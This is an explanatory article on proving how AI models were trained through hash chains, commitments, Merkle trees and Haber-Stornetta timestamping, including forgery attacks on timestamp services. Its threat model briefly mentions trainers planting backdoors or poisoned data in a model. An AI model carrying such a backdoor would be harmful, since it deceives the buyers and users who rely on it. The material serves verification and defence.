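# Hash-Chained Records of AI Training: What Linked Timestamps Prove and What They Cannot

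## Training in stages and the cryptographic tools involved

A hash-chained training record is a log in which each organisation that trains an AI model enters what it did. A hash, a short value computed from data, links each entry to earlier ones, so a reader can detect whether entries were later inserted, altered or reordered. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta published the underlying scheme in 1991 for dating ordinary documents. Its use for AI is newer, and it suits models that pass through several firms before they are sold.

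Suppose three trainers build a language model in stages. Trainer A pretrains it, starting from random weights (the billions of adjustable numbers that determine a model's output) and adjusting them over a large body of general text until the model predicts the next word well. Trainer B continues the training on specialist text, such as medical journals. Trainer C fine-tunes B's model on a much smaller set of example conversations and releases the result. A buyer, perhaps a hospital, has a description of each trainer's work and wants to know whether that work produced the released model. The buyer is a verifier, meaning anyone who checks a trainer's claim without trusting the trainer. B is also a verifier when it takes over A's model.

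Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe an education start-up that pays a trainer to fine-tune a model of 70 billion weights. The trainer could secretly add text that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain prompts set off), or save money by training less than agreed. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, say that even without malice, developers under competitive pressure may under-report how much training a model took and how many unplanned changes they made during it. The buyer cannot check how a model was trained by inspecting its weights, because nobody can tell from the weights which data produced them. Publishing the code and data is not enough either, because it does not prove that they produced those weights.

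In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) divide what such a buyer needs to know into two parts: that each process ran as claimed, and that its inputs were the outputs of the process before it. They knew of no working system that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's answers.

### Steps, checkpoints and stages

Training repeats one small operation, called a step, many thousands of times. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, and calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change to each weight would affect that error. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights.

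Most optimizers in current use have a memory. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model whose individual steps outsiders can recompute, and they used an optimizer called AdamW, which keeps two running averages, *m* and *v*, for every weight *w*. If *g* is the gradient and η the learning rate, then, leaving aside a correction for the earliest steps and a slight pull of the weights towards zero, one step does this:

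m′ = 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v′ = 0.95 v + 0.05 g²

w′ = w − η · m′ / (√v′ + 10⁻⁸)

The new weight depends on *m* and *v*, and so on gradients from earlier steps. Two trainers who start from the same weights and the same batch, but with different averages, will end up with different weights. A full description of a step therefore has five inputs and two outputs:

F(weights, optimizer state, data batch, settings, seed) → (new weights, new optimizer state)

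The settings include the learning rate and the batch size. The seed is the number from which the program derives its random choices. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), an early proposal for checking training, described a step as an update computed from the current weights, a batch and the settings. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole run as a state machine. The state consists of the weights and the optimizer state, and each step is a transition to the next state.

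A checkpoint is a saved state of training. It always holds the weights and sometimes the optimizer state. The model that Donaghy and colleagues trained, Open-1B, has 1.61 billion weights at two bytes each, about 3.2 gigabytes. The optimizer's two averages take four bytes each per weight, adding 12.9 gigabytes. To resume a run, a trainer needs the weights, the optimizer state, and the exact place in the data. For Open-1B, that place consisted of the number of documents already used from each source, the state of the random number generator, and a leftover fragment of text waiting for the next batch. Engineering problems broke the run of 80,957 steps into seven segments. The team restarted from a saved checkpoint each time and compared hashes on the steps that two segments had in common.

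A stage is one continuous part of a model's training carried out by one trainer, so the seven segments of Open-1B form a single stage, while the hospital's model has three stages. Each stage applies F repeatedly, using the output of one step as the input of the next. At a handover, B may receive only A's weights and start with *m* and *v* at zero. This is legitimate, but B has to state it, because resetting *m* and *v* leads to different weights than continuing with A's values.

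### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a standard choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "abc", for example, begins with ba7816bf. The same input always gives the same value, and changing one bit of the input gives a value with no visible relation to the old one.

A collision is two different inputs with the same hash. SHA-256 must have collisions, as Balan and colleagues note, because there are 2²⁵⁷ inputs of 257 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes. Users are protected because nobody knows a practical way to find one. A search that exploits no flaw in the function would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts.

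A hash can therefore serve as a name for a checkpoint. If A publishes the hash of its final checkpoint, B publishes the hash of its starting one, and the two hashes match, then the files are, for practical purposes, the same. Hashing takes little compute if trainers do it only occasionally. Arun and colleagues hashed weights and optimizer state on an ordinary processor in about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion weights and about 15 seconds for one with eight billion.

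Trainers often want to lock in data without revealing it. They can do this by publishing a commitment, a value that its author can later open by producing the data. A commitment must be binding, so that the author cannot open it to different data, and hiding, so that the value reveals nothing about the data before it is opened.

A bare hash is binding because collisions are hard to find, but it hides data poorly when outsiders can guess the data. Suppose C publishes the hash of its random seed. Seeds tend to be small numbers (Open-1B's was 42), so a rival can hash every number up to a billion in minutes and see which one matches. To prevent this, C can add a salt, a long random string *r*. C publishes H(r ‖ data), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", and reveals *r* only when it opens the commitment. The rival would then have to guess *r* as well, which is infeasible if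 *r* is 256 bits long. C needs a new salt for each commitment and must keep it, because C cannot open the commitment without it.

Whether to salt the commitment to a checkpoint is less obvious. Nobody will guess billions of weights, but anyone who already has a copy of A's model can hash it and discover that C's product descends from it. C may regard that as a leak, but the buyer wants to be able to make this match. If A salts its commitment, it has to pass on the salt before anyone else can make the comparison.

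### Signatures

A trainer uses a digital signature to show who issued a hash, because a hash alone does not identify the person who computed it. The trainer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The usual security requirement is that an attacker who has seen many signed messages cannot produce a valid signature on a new one. If A signs the hash of its final checkpoint, B can show the buyer that the holder of A's key signed it. A cannot easily disown the hash without claiming that someone stole the key, but the signature does not show whether what A signed is true.

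Events in December 2026 affect which signature scheme a trainer should pick. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and did not mention hash functions, but they said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the wording of a US government notice that 256-bit elliptic-curve schemes, including the widely used signature scheme Ed25519, are likely broken or significantly weaker than cryptographers had thought. Valsorda considers ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard, sound. This is one engineer's reading, not an official finding. Still, an ML-DSA signature takes only a few kilobytes,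 far less than a checkpoint, so a trainer setting up keys now has little reason to choose the older schemes alone.

### Merkle trees

With a Merkle tree, a trainer can commit to a large collection through one hash and later open a single item. Every leaf of the tree is the hash of a piece of data, and every other node is the hash of its children. Suppose B's specialist text consists of four files, d₁ to d₄. B computes:

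h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

B publishes only the root. If the buyer later asks whether d₃ belongs to the collection, B hands over d₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The buyer computes h₃ from d₃, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, then compares the result with the published root. B would need to find a hash collision to pass off a different file as d₃. The other three files stay private, provided B has salted any that the buyer could guess. Without salt, the buyer could test guesses against h₄.

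Each doubling of the collection adds one hash to such a proof. The text collection for Open-1B holds 332.2 million documents. In a tree with one leaf per document, a proof for any one of them would need at most 29 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte. Srivastava and colleagues instead use hashes of successive checkpoints as the leaves, so that one root covers the history of a run.

### Why a repeated step can give different numbers

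To test A's account, the buyer might rerun some of A's steps and compare hashes. An honest A can fail this test because real hardware can compute different outputs of F from the same inputs. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of binary digits, and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. Adding them in that order with 32-bit numbers, then rounding to 16 bits, gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two numbers gives 23.375.

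A graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for training, performs thousands of additions in parallel, and different GPU models divide the work differently. Variable delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes of differing results. Some hardware computes a × b + c with one rounding and some with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same seed also yields different random sequences on different kinds of processor. Many software frameworks offer a deterministic mode, but it only ensures that repeated runs on the same machine give the same result. Donaghy and colleagues use "reproducibility" for the stronger property that different machines produce results identical in every bit.

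The differences between GPUs' results start out tiny. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave three NVIDIA GPU models identical inputs for seven matrix multiplications, the operation that makes up most of a language model's computation. With NVIDIA's standard software library, none of the seven produced the same bits on all three GPUs. Where two GPUs' results did not match, 88 to 99 per cent of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale.

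Cooper and colleagues studied finished models, where differences this small rarely change the generated text. Small differences matter more during training, because each step starts from the result of the last. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model. Srivastava and colleagues found that training diverged between three types of GPU even when the software version, seed and deterministic settings were the same.

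A difference in the last bit changes the hash as completely as fraud would, so a mismatch after a rerun on other hardware is weak evidence against A. Handovers do not have this problem, since copying a file preserves every bit. By 2026 Donaghy and colleagues had made every step of Open-1B reproducible across several kinds of processor by fixing the order of operations, at about five times the cost of ordinary optimised training, though Aguirre and Millet had written in 2024 that reproducing a given set of weights was generally not feasible.

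### Four claims about the released model

The hospital's question covers four separate claims, and each concerns a different part of the case.

A buyer may need to know that a record existed by a certain time. Suppose a medical board publishes an examination on 1 June, and B says that its specialist text cannot contain the questions because B fixed the collection in May. The buyer needs to know that B's commitment to those files existed before 1 June. Proof of this sets only a latest date for the files, which may be years older.

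The order of the records can also matter, even when nobody knows their dates. The buyer wants A's record of its final checkpoint to precede B's record of starting from it. Within C's stage, the buyer wants the settings recorded before the results. Otherwise, C could have tried twenty runs and described only the best one.

The claim that the records have not changed covers the period after release. A year later, a publisher may accuse A of training on its books, and A may wish its record listed other sources. The buyer needs to know that the entry now on display is the one A originally filed.

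The claim of correct computation covers the steps within each stage. It holds for C if every step from B's checkpoint to the released model is the result of applying F to the batches, settings and seeds that C stated. The claim would be false if C mixed in undisclosed conversations, and Donaghy and colleagues cite evidence that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor.

One of these claims can be false while another is true. C could file a false account of its fine-tuning on time and in the right order, and never alter it afterward. A may have trained exactly as it says but have no dated record of it.

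## How Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps work

A trainer who wants a dated record faces a problem that inventors solved on paper with the laboratory notebook. Its pages were numbered and sewn in, the inventor left none blank, and a notary or manager stamped or signed it at intervals. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) observed that this practice works because tampering with paper leaves marks and somebody impartial has seen the pages. Changing a digital file leaves no such marks, so they wanted to date the data itself in a way that would reveal a change of even one bit and prevent anyone from attaching a false time. This had to hold even for the company issuing the timestamps, since a client might persuade it to lie.

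It is easy to prove that something happened after a given date. For example, a photograph of a hostage holding a newspaper must have been taken after the newspaper was printed. Proving that something happened before a given date is harder. The newspaper doesn't help, because someone could have kept it and taken the photograph years later. Benaloh and de Mare (1992) recall in *Efficient Broadcast Time-Stamping* that researchers had thought this kind of proof impossible because it seems to require people to forget information. Trainer B needs such a proof to show that its medical texts were fixed before the examination of 1 June.

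B cannot produce it alone. If B computes a stamp from its files and some information about the date, B can run the same computation in July and get the same stamp. Moran, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2008), in *Non-Interactive Timestamping in the Bounded Storage Model*, generalize this argument to show that when honest users send nothing to anyone at the time of stamping, a forger can later do everything they would have done. Their own scheme avoids this problem only by broadcasting a random string too long for the forger to store. So B has to send something out before 1 June. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, state the principle that B must use the document to cause an event that others can observe.

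### Designs that depend on an honest service

The simplest design is a digital safe-deposit box. B sends its whole text collection to a timestamping service, which records the date and keeps a copy to compare if there is a dispute. This dates the collection, but the service and any eavesdropper can read it, and a larger collection takes longer to send and more space to store. The service may also garble, misdate or lose the copy, or agree with B to record a false date.

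Sending only a hash removes the first two difficulties, because the service never sees the text and the size of the file no longer matters. In a dispute, B produces the files and anyone can hash them. But the service still has to keep a register, and it can lose or misdate an entry.

Haber and Stornetta next had the service add the date and time to the hash, sign the result and return it. B checks at once that the hash and time are right, then keeps the signed certificate. The service no longer needs an archive, so its later carelessness cannot hurt B. But it can still collude by signing a certificate in July that is dated 20 May, and the signature will be just as valid as one it made in May.

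Haber and Stornetta's 1991 paper describes two schemes for dealing with a timestamping service that might be dishonest. One makes it hard for the service to produce a false time, and the other spreads the necessary trust over the clients.

### The linking scheme

The first scheme relies on nobody knowing in advance which clients will ask for timestamps or which hashes they will submit. The service must copy data from each request into the certificate for the next request.

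The *n*th request consists of a hash yₙ and the client's identification number idₙ. The service signs and returns this certificate:

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ)

Here tₙ is the time and Lₙ is the linking information, which the service takes from the previous request:

Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

The last item is a hash of the previous linking information, which contains a hash of the linking information before it. Lₙ therefore depends on every earlier request, although its length stays the same. After the next request arrives, the service sends the client idₙ₊₁, the ID number of whoever made that request. The client keeps this number with the signed certificate, and the two together form the timestamp.

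Suppose that on 20 May a law firm (client 7) makes request 41 at 10:02, B (client 12) makes request 42 at 10:05, and a photographer (client 19) makes request 43 at 10:09. The service issues:

C₄₁ = (41, 10:02, 7, y₄₁; L₄₁)

C₄₂ = (42, 10:05, 12, y₄₂; L₄₂), where L₄₂ = (10:02, 7, y₄₁, H(L₄₁))

C₄₃ = (43, 10:09, 19, y₄₃; L₄₃), where L₄₃ = (10:05, 12, y₄₂, H(L₄₂))

It then tells B that the next client was number 19. From 10:09 onward the photographer holds a signed certificate containing B's hash.

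A year later the hospital challenges B's date. B hands over the text collection, C₄₂ with its signature, and the number 19. The hospital hashes the collection, compares the result with y₄₂ and checks the signature. So far it knows only that the service vouched for the time.

To test for collusion, the hospital asks client 19, the photographer, for its timestamp. L₄₃ should contain 10:05, 12 and y₄₂, and its last item should equal the hash of the L₄₂ in B's certificate. The photographer can also name the client who made request 44, so the hospital can keep checking later timestamps. It can check earlier ones too, because L₄₂ identifies client 7, the law firm. If the law firm has since swapped its document for another, the new document's hash will not match the y₄₁ inside L₄₂. Changing L₄₂ to match would change its hash, and L₄₃ already contains the original hash.

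### Why forward-dating and back-dating fail

Forward-dating means issuing a certificate with a future date. To give a client a certificate in May dated 1 July, the service would have to include the time, client number and hash of the last request before 1 July, which no client has made yet. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts notes that this protection assumes future requests are uncertain enough and sufficiently beyond the service's control. A service with a handful of friendly clients could arrange the later requests in May.

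Back-dating is the fraud that would help B. Suppose that in June, after the examination is published, B adds the questions to its collection and asks the service to pretend that it stamped this version at 10:05 on 20 May. The service can easily sign a new C₄₂ with the new hash, but the photographer's C₄₃ contains the old hash.

B might then recruit the photographer, and the service might sign a new C₄₃ to match. But that changes L₄₃, and whoever made request 44 holds a certificate containing the original H(L₄₃). To match that certificate, the new L₄₃ would need the same hash as the old one, so the forgers would have to find a collision for H. Inserting an extra entry between two existing ones fails for the same reason.

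### Fabricated chains

These arguments assume that the challenger eventually reaches a certificate held by an honest client. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the service could prepare a whole chain of false certificates, "long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger that one anticipates". This would take little computation, since each link needs one hash and one signature. The service would have more trouble finding clients, because each false certificate needs one who will answer the challenger.

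Mike Just showed in *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* (1998) that the service needs only one false certificate if it attaches it to the genuine chain. In the example, B prepares by regularly timestamping meaningless files, one of which happens to be request 42. The law firm's timestamp therefore names client 12 as the next client. In July, after many more requests, the service signs a second certificate numbered 42. It contains the hash of B's doctored collection, a time of 10:05 on 20 May, and the same link back to the law firm. The service then links the next genuine request in July to this certificate.

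The chain now has a fork. If the hospital works backward from the doctored collection, it reaches the law firm, whose record correctly names client 12. If it works forward, it reaches an honest client who received a certificate containing the doctored hash. Creating the fork required no hash collision, and B is the service's only accomplice.

The fraud leaves two traces. One link jumps from May to July, and sequence numbers repeat on the two branches. The published procedure sets no limit on the time between requests and examines one document at a time, so Just doubted that a challenger following it would catch either trace. Comparing two documents works better, because no path of links leads from the doctored collection to the photographer's certificate, and B therefore cannot prove that the collection came first. The fork falsifies the stated time but cannot fake an order that the verifier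 checks link by link.

Even after discovery, Just points out, the service could claim that somebody had stolen its signing key, and a judge could not tell which branch was genuine. Haber and Stornetta had written that they could prove the linking scheme secure under a standard assumption, but they printed neither the proof nor an exact definition of security. Just showed that collision resistance alone does not remove the need to trust the service. Just therefore considers it a necessary part of the scheme to publish a hash regularly, for instance in a newspaper, as Bayer and colleagues had proposed.

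### Linking each request to several others

The scheme also depends on clients who have no stake in the dispute. If the photographer has deleted C₄₃, the hospital cannot take its first step forward. Benaloh and de Mare noted of a similar chain that one participant who refuses to produce its documents can ruin the whole check. In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues (1998) also point out that the work of checking grows in proportion to the number of timestamps between two documents, so a single check may take as much work as building the chain did.

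Haber and Stornetta's second version eases both problems by linking each request to the *k* requests before it:

Lₙ = [(tₙ₋ₖ, idₙ₋ₖ, yₙ₋ₖ, H(Lₙ₋ₖ)), …, (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))]

After *k* further requests, the service sends the client the ID numbers of the *k* clients who made them, and any one of those clients can confirm the timestamp. If one client in five has lost its certificate, independently of the others, a challenger with a single link to follow gets stuck at the first step one time in five, but with *k* = 10 this happens only about once in ten million cases. The challenger can also skip up to ten places at a time.

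In exchange, clients store more and wait longer. An entry with two 32-byte hashes and eight bytes each for the time and the client number takes 80 bytes, so ten entries take 800. Haber and Stornetta add that a forger inserting a document into the existing stream would now need *k* inputs with the same hash instead of two. Just's attack still works because it doesn't need a collision. B stamps *k* meaningless files in a row instead of one.

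### Witnesses chosen by the document's hash

The other scheme in the 1991 paper needs no central service. The client asks *k* other clients to sign a statement of the time. The document's hash determines which clients to ask, so the client cannot choose signers who would collude with it.

B uses its hash *y* as the seed of a pseudorandom generator G, a public algorithm that stretches a short input into a long output that looks random. Everyone interprets the output in the same way, as a list of client numbers:

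G(y) = (id₁, id₂, …, idₖ)

B sends *y* and its own number to each client on the list, and each returns a signed message containing *y*, B's number and the current time. The timestamp consists of the request and the *k* signatures. The hospital checks the timestamp by computing G(y) and verifying the signatures, without contacting anyone.

In their patent *Method for secure time-stamping of digital documents* (1992), filed in August 1990, Haber and Stornetta give an example with 1,000 clients, numbered 0 to 999, and three witnesses. To choose the witnesses, they hash repeatedly, starting from the document's hash, and divide each result by 1,000. The remainders select clients 487, 571 and 598.

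To forge a time, B needs a document whose hash selects only clients willing to lie. If a fraction ε of clients is corrupt, each of the *k* places on the list goes to a corrupt client with probability ε, so all *k* do with probability εᵏ. B can change a comma and hash the document again until every client on the list is corrupt, which takes ε⁻ᵏ attempts on average. If *k* is 3 and half the clients are corrupt, B needs only eight attempts on average.

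The designer therefore picks *k* to make the search infeasible. For an expected cost of 2⁸⁰ attempts:

ε⁻ᵏ = 2⁸⁰, so k = 80 / log₂(1/ε)

When half the clients are corrupt, log₂(1/ε) is 1 and *k* is 80. When 90 per cent are corrupt, log₂(1/0.9) is about 0.152 and *k* is about 527. To match the 2¹²⁸ attempts of a collision search on SHA-256, the lists would need 128 and about 843 names respectively. These numbers are large but not absurd, given how many clients may be corrupt. The set of corrupt clients can change from day to day, as long as their share stays below ε.

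Haber and Stornetta remark that a real forger must also find a plausible document that hashes to a convenient value. B can avoid this problem by stamping a salted commitment, because each new salt gives a new hash without changing the files.

A more serious difficulty is that some witnesses will be offline. Haber and Stornetta suggest accepting signatures from any *k′* of the *k* clients on the list and lengthening the list to compensate. If half the clients are corrupt and the system accepts 60 signatures from a list of 80, B needs about 230,000 attempts on average to find a list with at least 60 corrupt names, instead of the 2⁸⁰ needed when all 80 must sign. A laptop can make 230,000 attempts in well under a second. To bring the number of attempts back up to 2⁸⁰ while still letting a quarter of the witnesses be absent, the list would need roughly 400 names.

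In *A Distributed Time Stamping Scheme*, Bonnecaze, Liardet and colleagues (2005) examined a looser rule for a network of 36 servers, 12 of them colluding. Each request went to 12 servers chosen at random, and a majority decided the time. They concluded that an attacker who kept resubmitting a slightly altered document would succeed after about ten tries. Their calculation counts draws in which exactly half the chosen servers collude, but their rule requires a strict majority. Colluding servers form a strict majority about once in 32 draws, which is still too often to stop an attacker who can keep resubmitting. Random selection works when there are many witnesses and nearly all of them must sign.

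A witness scheme collects all its evidence at the time of the request, so answering a later challenge requires no one's cooperation. But the requester must reach dozens or hundreds of clients and get prompt signed replies. The linking scheme depends less on the network and more on people keeping records. It also fixes the exact order of requests, which Bayer and colleagues considered the reason to prefer it for records such as laboratory notebooks. Order matters in a training history too.

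### What a timestamp dates

A link alone places a request only between its neighbours. B's request falls between the law firm's and the photographer's, which came seven minutes apart, but on a quiet service the gap might be a week. Haber and Stornetta therefore recommend linking where requests arrive often enough to give users the precision they need.

The service supplies the clock times, and Buldas and colleagues warn against taking them for granted. They suggest that a verifier who wants a reliable time should stamp a nonce, a long random number that nobody could have stamped before. Suppose the hospital does this on 31 May. If a path of links leads forward from B's certificate to the hospital's, then B's hash existed by 31 May, whatever the service's clock showed. The verifier has to stamp the nonce at the time, which a buyer who arrives a year later cannot do.

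Both schemes show when a document was stamped, not when it was created, which may have been much earlier. As Buldas and colleagues note, a link from one timestamp to a later one also does not show that the second document was written after the service issued the first timestamp. If A stamps a file on Monday and B stamps one on Tuesday, B's file may still be older.

Haber and Stornetta describe making timestamping part of creating a record, so that the links limit when the record itself could have been created. Their example is a telephone switch that cannot process a call until it receives linking information from the previous call, and that passes on new linking information when the call ends. The call must have come after the previous call supplied its information and before the next call, which contains evidence of it. Haber and Stornetta suggest the same arrangement for stock trades and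 currency exchanges.

Buldas and colleagues apply the idea to signing a document. The signer first timestamps a nonce, then signs the document together with that timestamp, and finally timestamps the signature. The signature must have been made between the two stamps, so stamps a minute apart fix the time of signing to within a minute, though the text of the document may be years older.

The hashes that other clients hold establish a certificate's position in the sequence. The constraint on time therefore does not depend on digital signatures, as Haber and Stornetta say in the paper, and their patent calls the service's signature potentially superfluous. A signature shows that the service issued a certificate, which stops outsiders from inventing one. Someone who stole the service's signing key could do what a dishonest service can do, such as start a false branch, but could not change the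 certificates in other people's files.

Stamping can help show whether a document has been altered, even when its date matters little, if the author did not yet know what to alter when filing it. Haber and Stornetta call such documents "tamper-unpredictable". Their example is a company that produces many documents a day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company stamped every document when it was created, it cannot alter the incriminating ones undetected once it learns which they are. To save expense, the company can put each document's hash in a daily log and stamp only the log, which also makes it possible to detect missing documents.

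Trainer A's list of sources fits this description if A filed it before anyone complained about the books. C's account of its fine-tuning may not, because C may already have had something to hide when it filed. Haber and Stornetta conjectured that no purely algorithmic method could give a document more credibility than timestamping does.

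## Hash trees, published roots and public logs

Checking a date on Haber and Stornetta's chain depends on other clients having kept their certificates, and a dishonest service can fork the chain. Publishing the links would solve both problems, but no newspaper will print a hash for every request a busy service receives. Bayer and colleagues noted that many requests would be for routine transactions of little historical interest. They proposed merging many requests into one hash and publishing only that hash.

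### One root for a million requests

The service collects requests for a fixed period, called a round. It makes their hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree and publishes the root. Each client keeps its document and the sibling hashes needed to recompute the root from it, noting whether each hash goes on the left or the right. In a round of N requests, that is log₂ N hashes, rounded up. For a million requests, a client keeps 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and 20 SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes.

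Suppose B stamps its medical texts on 20 May and the service prints that week's root in a newspaper on 24 May. A year later B gives the hospital the texts and the 20 hashes. The hospital recomputes the root and checks it against a library's copy of the newspaper. It doesn't need a signature or any help from the service or the photographer. The service can still sign a false certificate in July, but it cannot connect B's doctored texts to the root of 24 May without finding a hash collision.

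An anchor is a hash published so widely that nobody can change it afterwards. Bayer and colleagues suggested publishing hashes in newspapers because libraries in many places keep them on microfilm. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that security then depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. Nobody has to trust an agent or keep a key secret.

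Publishing only once a week makes the dates less precise. The root shows only that B's texts existed before the newspaper went to press, so a root printed on 7 June would not help B even if B had sent its hash on 30 May. Clients who want finer dates have to record the service's more frequent broadcasts themselves. Bayer and colleagues add that a tree does not guarantee a minimum number of witnesses, so on a quiet night B's hash might be the only leaf.

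### Setting an earliest date

An anchor sets a latest date for a record. Bayer and colleagues say that to set an earliest date, the author must include something in the record that nobody could have predicted before that date. A record that contains such a value and leads to a later anchor must have been completed after the value became known and before the anchor was made.

Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) gives news headlines and stock prices as examples of such values, but some news is too easy to guess. A share's closing price may have only a few thousand plausible values, so C could prepare a version of its record for each and keep the one with the actual price. The hash of a whole front page is much harder to predict. A public source of random numbers also works if its operator is honest. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*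 (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes one run by NIST, which publishes signed and timestamped random values, and warns that a compromised source could choose or foresee them. Last week's published root is another option. It depends on every request in its round, so nobody could have known it in advance if at least one client outside the plot submitted an unguessable hash.

To show that a record was made after the value appeared, C has to use the value in making the record. If C attaches this morning's headline to a file it finished last year, the combined hash shows only that C attached the headline recently. C could instead derive the random seed of a training run from the value. The seed affects the order of the batches, so a run that uses it cannot have started before the value appeared. The buyer would still have to check that C used that seed.

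### Order within a round

The linear chain fixed the order of all requests, but a tree does not. If A's record of its final checkpoint and B's record of starting from it arrive in the same round, the service can put either one first, and both arrangements give a valid root. The rounds themselves do have a reliable order, because the service hashes the value for the previous round into the new one:

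Rᵣ = H(rootᵣ ‖ Rᵣ₋₁)

Buldas and colleagues objected in 1998 that verifiers must either trust the service about order within a round or insist on very short rounds, which are inefficient per document when there are few requests. They say that rounds lasted one second in the Digital Notary system, the product of Surety, a company founded in 1994 by scientists from the research firm Bellcore. The computing trade article *Protecting Data with a Digital Notary* (ESJ, 1999) put Surety's traffic at about 600,000 hashes a week. A week has 604,800 seconds, so at that rate an average round held about one request, and the tree had little to merge.

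Buldas and colleagues wanted what they call relative temporal authentication: a verifier with two stamped documents should be able to tell which came first, without trusting the service and without retracing the whole chain. They went back to a single chain and gave each request a second link that reaches further back:

Hₙ = H(n, Xₙ)

Lₙ = H(Hₙ, Lₙ₋₁, L_f(n))

Here Xₙ is the *n*th document submitted, and the function f determines which earlier request the second link goes to. It is defined by f(n) = n − 2^h(n) + 1. If n is one less than a power of two, n = 2ᵏ − 1, then h(n) = k. Otherwise, h(n) = h(n + 1 − 2ᵏ⁻¹), where 2ᵏ⁻¹ is the largest power of two not above n. The first fifteen values are:

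| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(n) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 | 0 |

Most of these links are short, but a few cover a long distance. Suppose A's record is number 4 and B's is number 10. A verifier who has L₄ computes:

L₅ = H(H₅, L₄, L₄)

L₆ = H(H₆, L₅, L₃)

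L₇ = H(H₇, L₆, L₀)

L₁₀ = H(H₁₀, L₉, L₇)

The verifier then compares the result with the L₁₀ in B's timestamp. The verifier also needs some other values, such as H₆ and L₃, but nobody can invent values that lead to the right L₁₀ without finding a collision. This path has four steps where a linear chain would have six, and the difference grows with the length of the chain. Buldas and colleagues proved that, for k above 2, the path between any two requests numbered below 2ᵏ takes at most 3k − 5 steps. For a million requests, k is 20 and the limit is 55 steps, while a linear chain could need almost a million.

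The service still prints a value in the newspaper at the end of each round, and each client's timestamp contains a path back to the last printed value and another forward to the next. Two clients from the same round can therefore use their timestamps alone to prove which came first. If the clients are from different rounds, the verifier also needs some of the values for the rounds in between. An honest service falsely accused of issuing a timestamp can defend itself by producing every timestamp from that round, recomputing the printed value from them, and showing that the disputed one is missing.

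Even a perfect path from record 4 to record 10 does not show whether B's document already existed when A filed. B can prove that it did not by copying L₄ into the document before submitting it, since nobody could have known L₄ before A filed. The path also gives no clock time. To establish one, the verifier needs an anchor, or a nonce that it stamped itself.

### Anchors in newspapers and in Bitcoin

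Surety turned the published root into a commercial product. According to Surety's *Our Technology*, the company maintains a chain of summary values, each computed from all the hashes received up to that time, and prints one of them every week in a notice in *The New York Times*. NYSSCPA's *Inventors of Blockchain Explain Project's Humble Beginnings, Sound Warnings About Its Future* reports that one of the inventors pointed to such a notice at an event and said that every bit of the number depended on every request since 1995.

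A Surety customer can prove a date from the certificate and the printed value alone, so the proof would still hold if the company closed. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* says the service hashes each file with two different functions, SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160, as a precaution. In July 2026 the company's website still promoted the service and the printing of its values in the *Times*. A buyer who relies on such a certificate should still find the printed notice, because the proof depends on it.

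Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta, replaces the single service with a chain that thousands of computers maintain. Each block of transactions contains the hash of the previous block and the root of a Merkle tree over its own transactions. To add a block, a computer must find a number that makes the block's hash unusually small, which takes an enormous number of attempts. To insert B's doctored texts into a block from May, a forger would have to repeat this work for that block and every later one, and overtake everyone else extending the chain. According to doc.surf's *trusted timestamping*, this would take more computing power than the rest of the network combined.

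OpenTimestamps, a free tool, uses the 1992 idea again to avoid paying for a Bitcoin transaction for each document. Its servers collect hashes from many users, build a tree and place the root in one transaction. A user's proof is the path from the document's hash to a block, and anyone with a copy of the blockchain can check it without contacting those servers.

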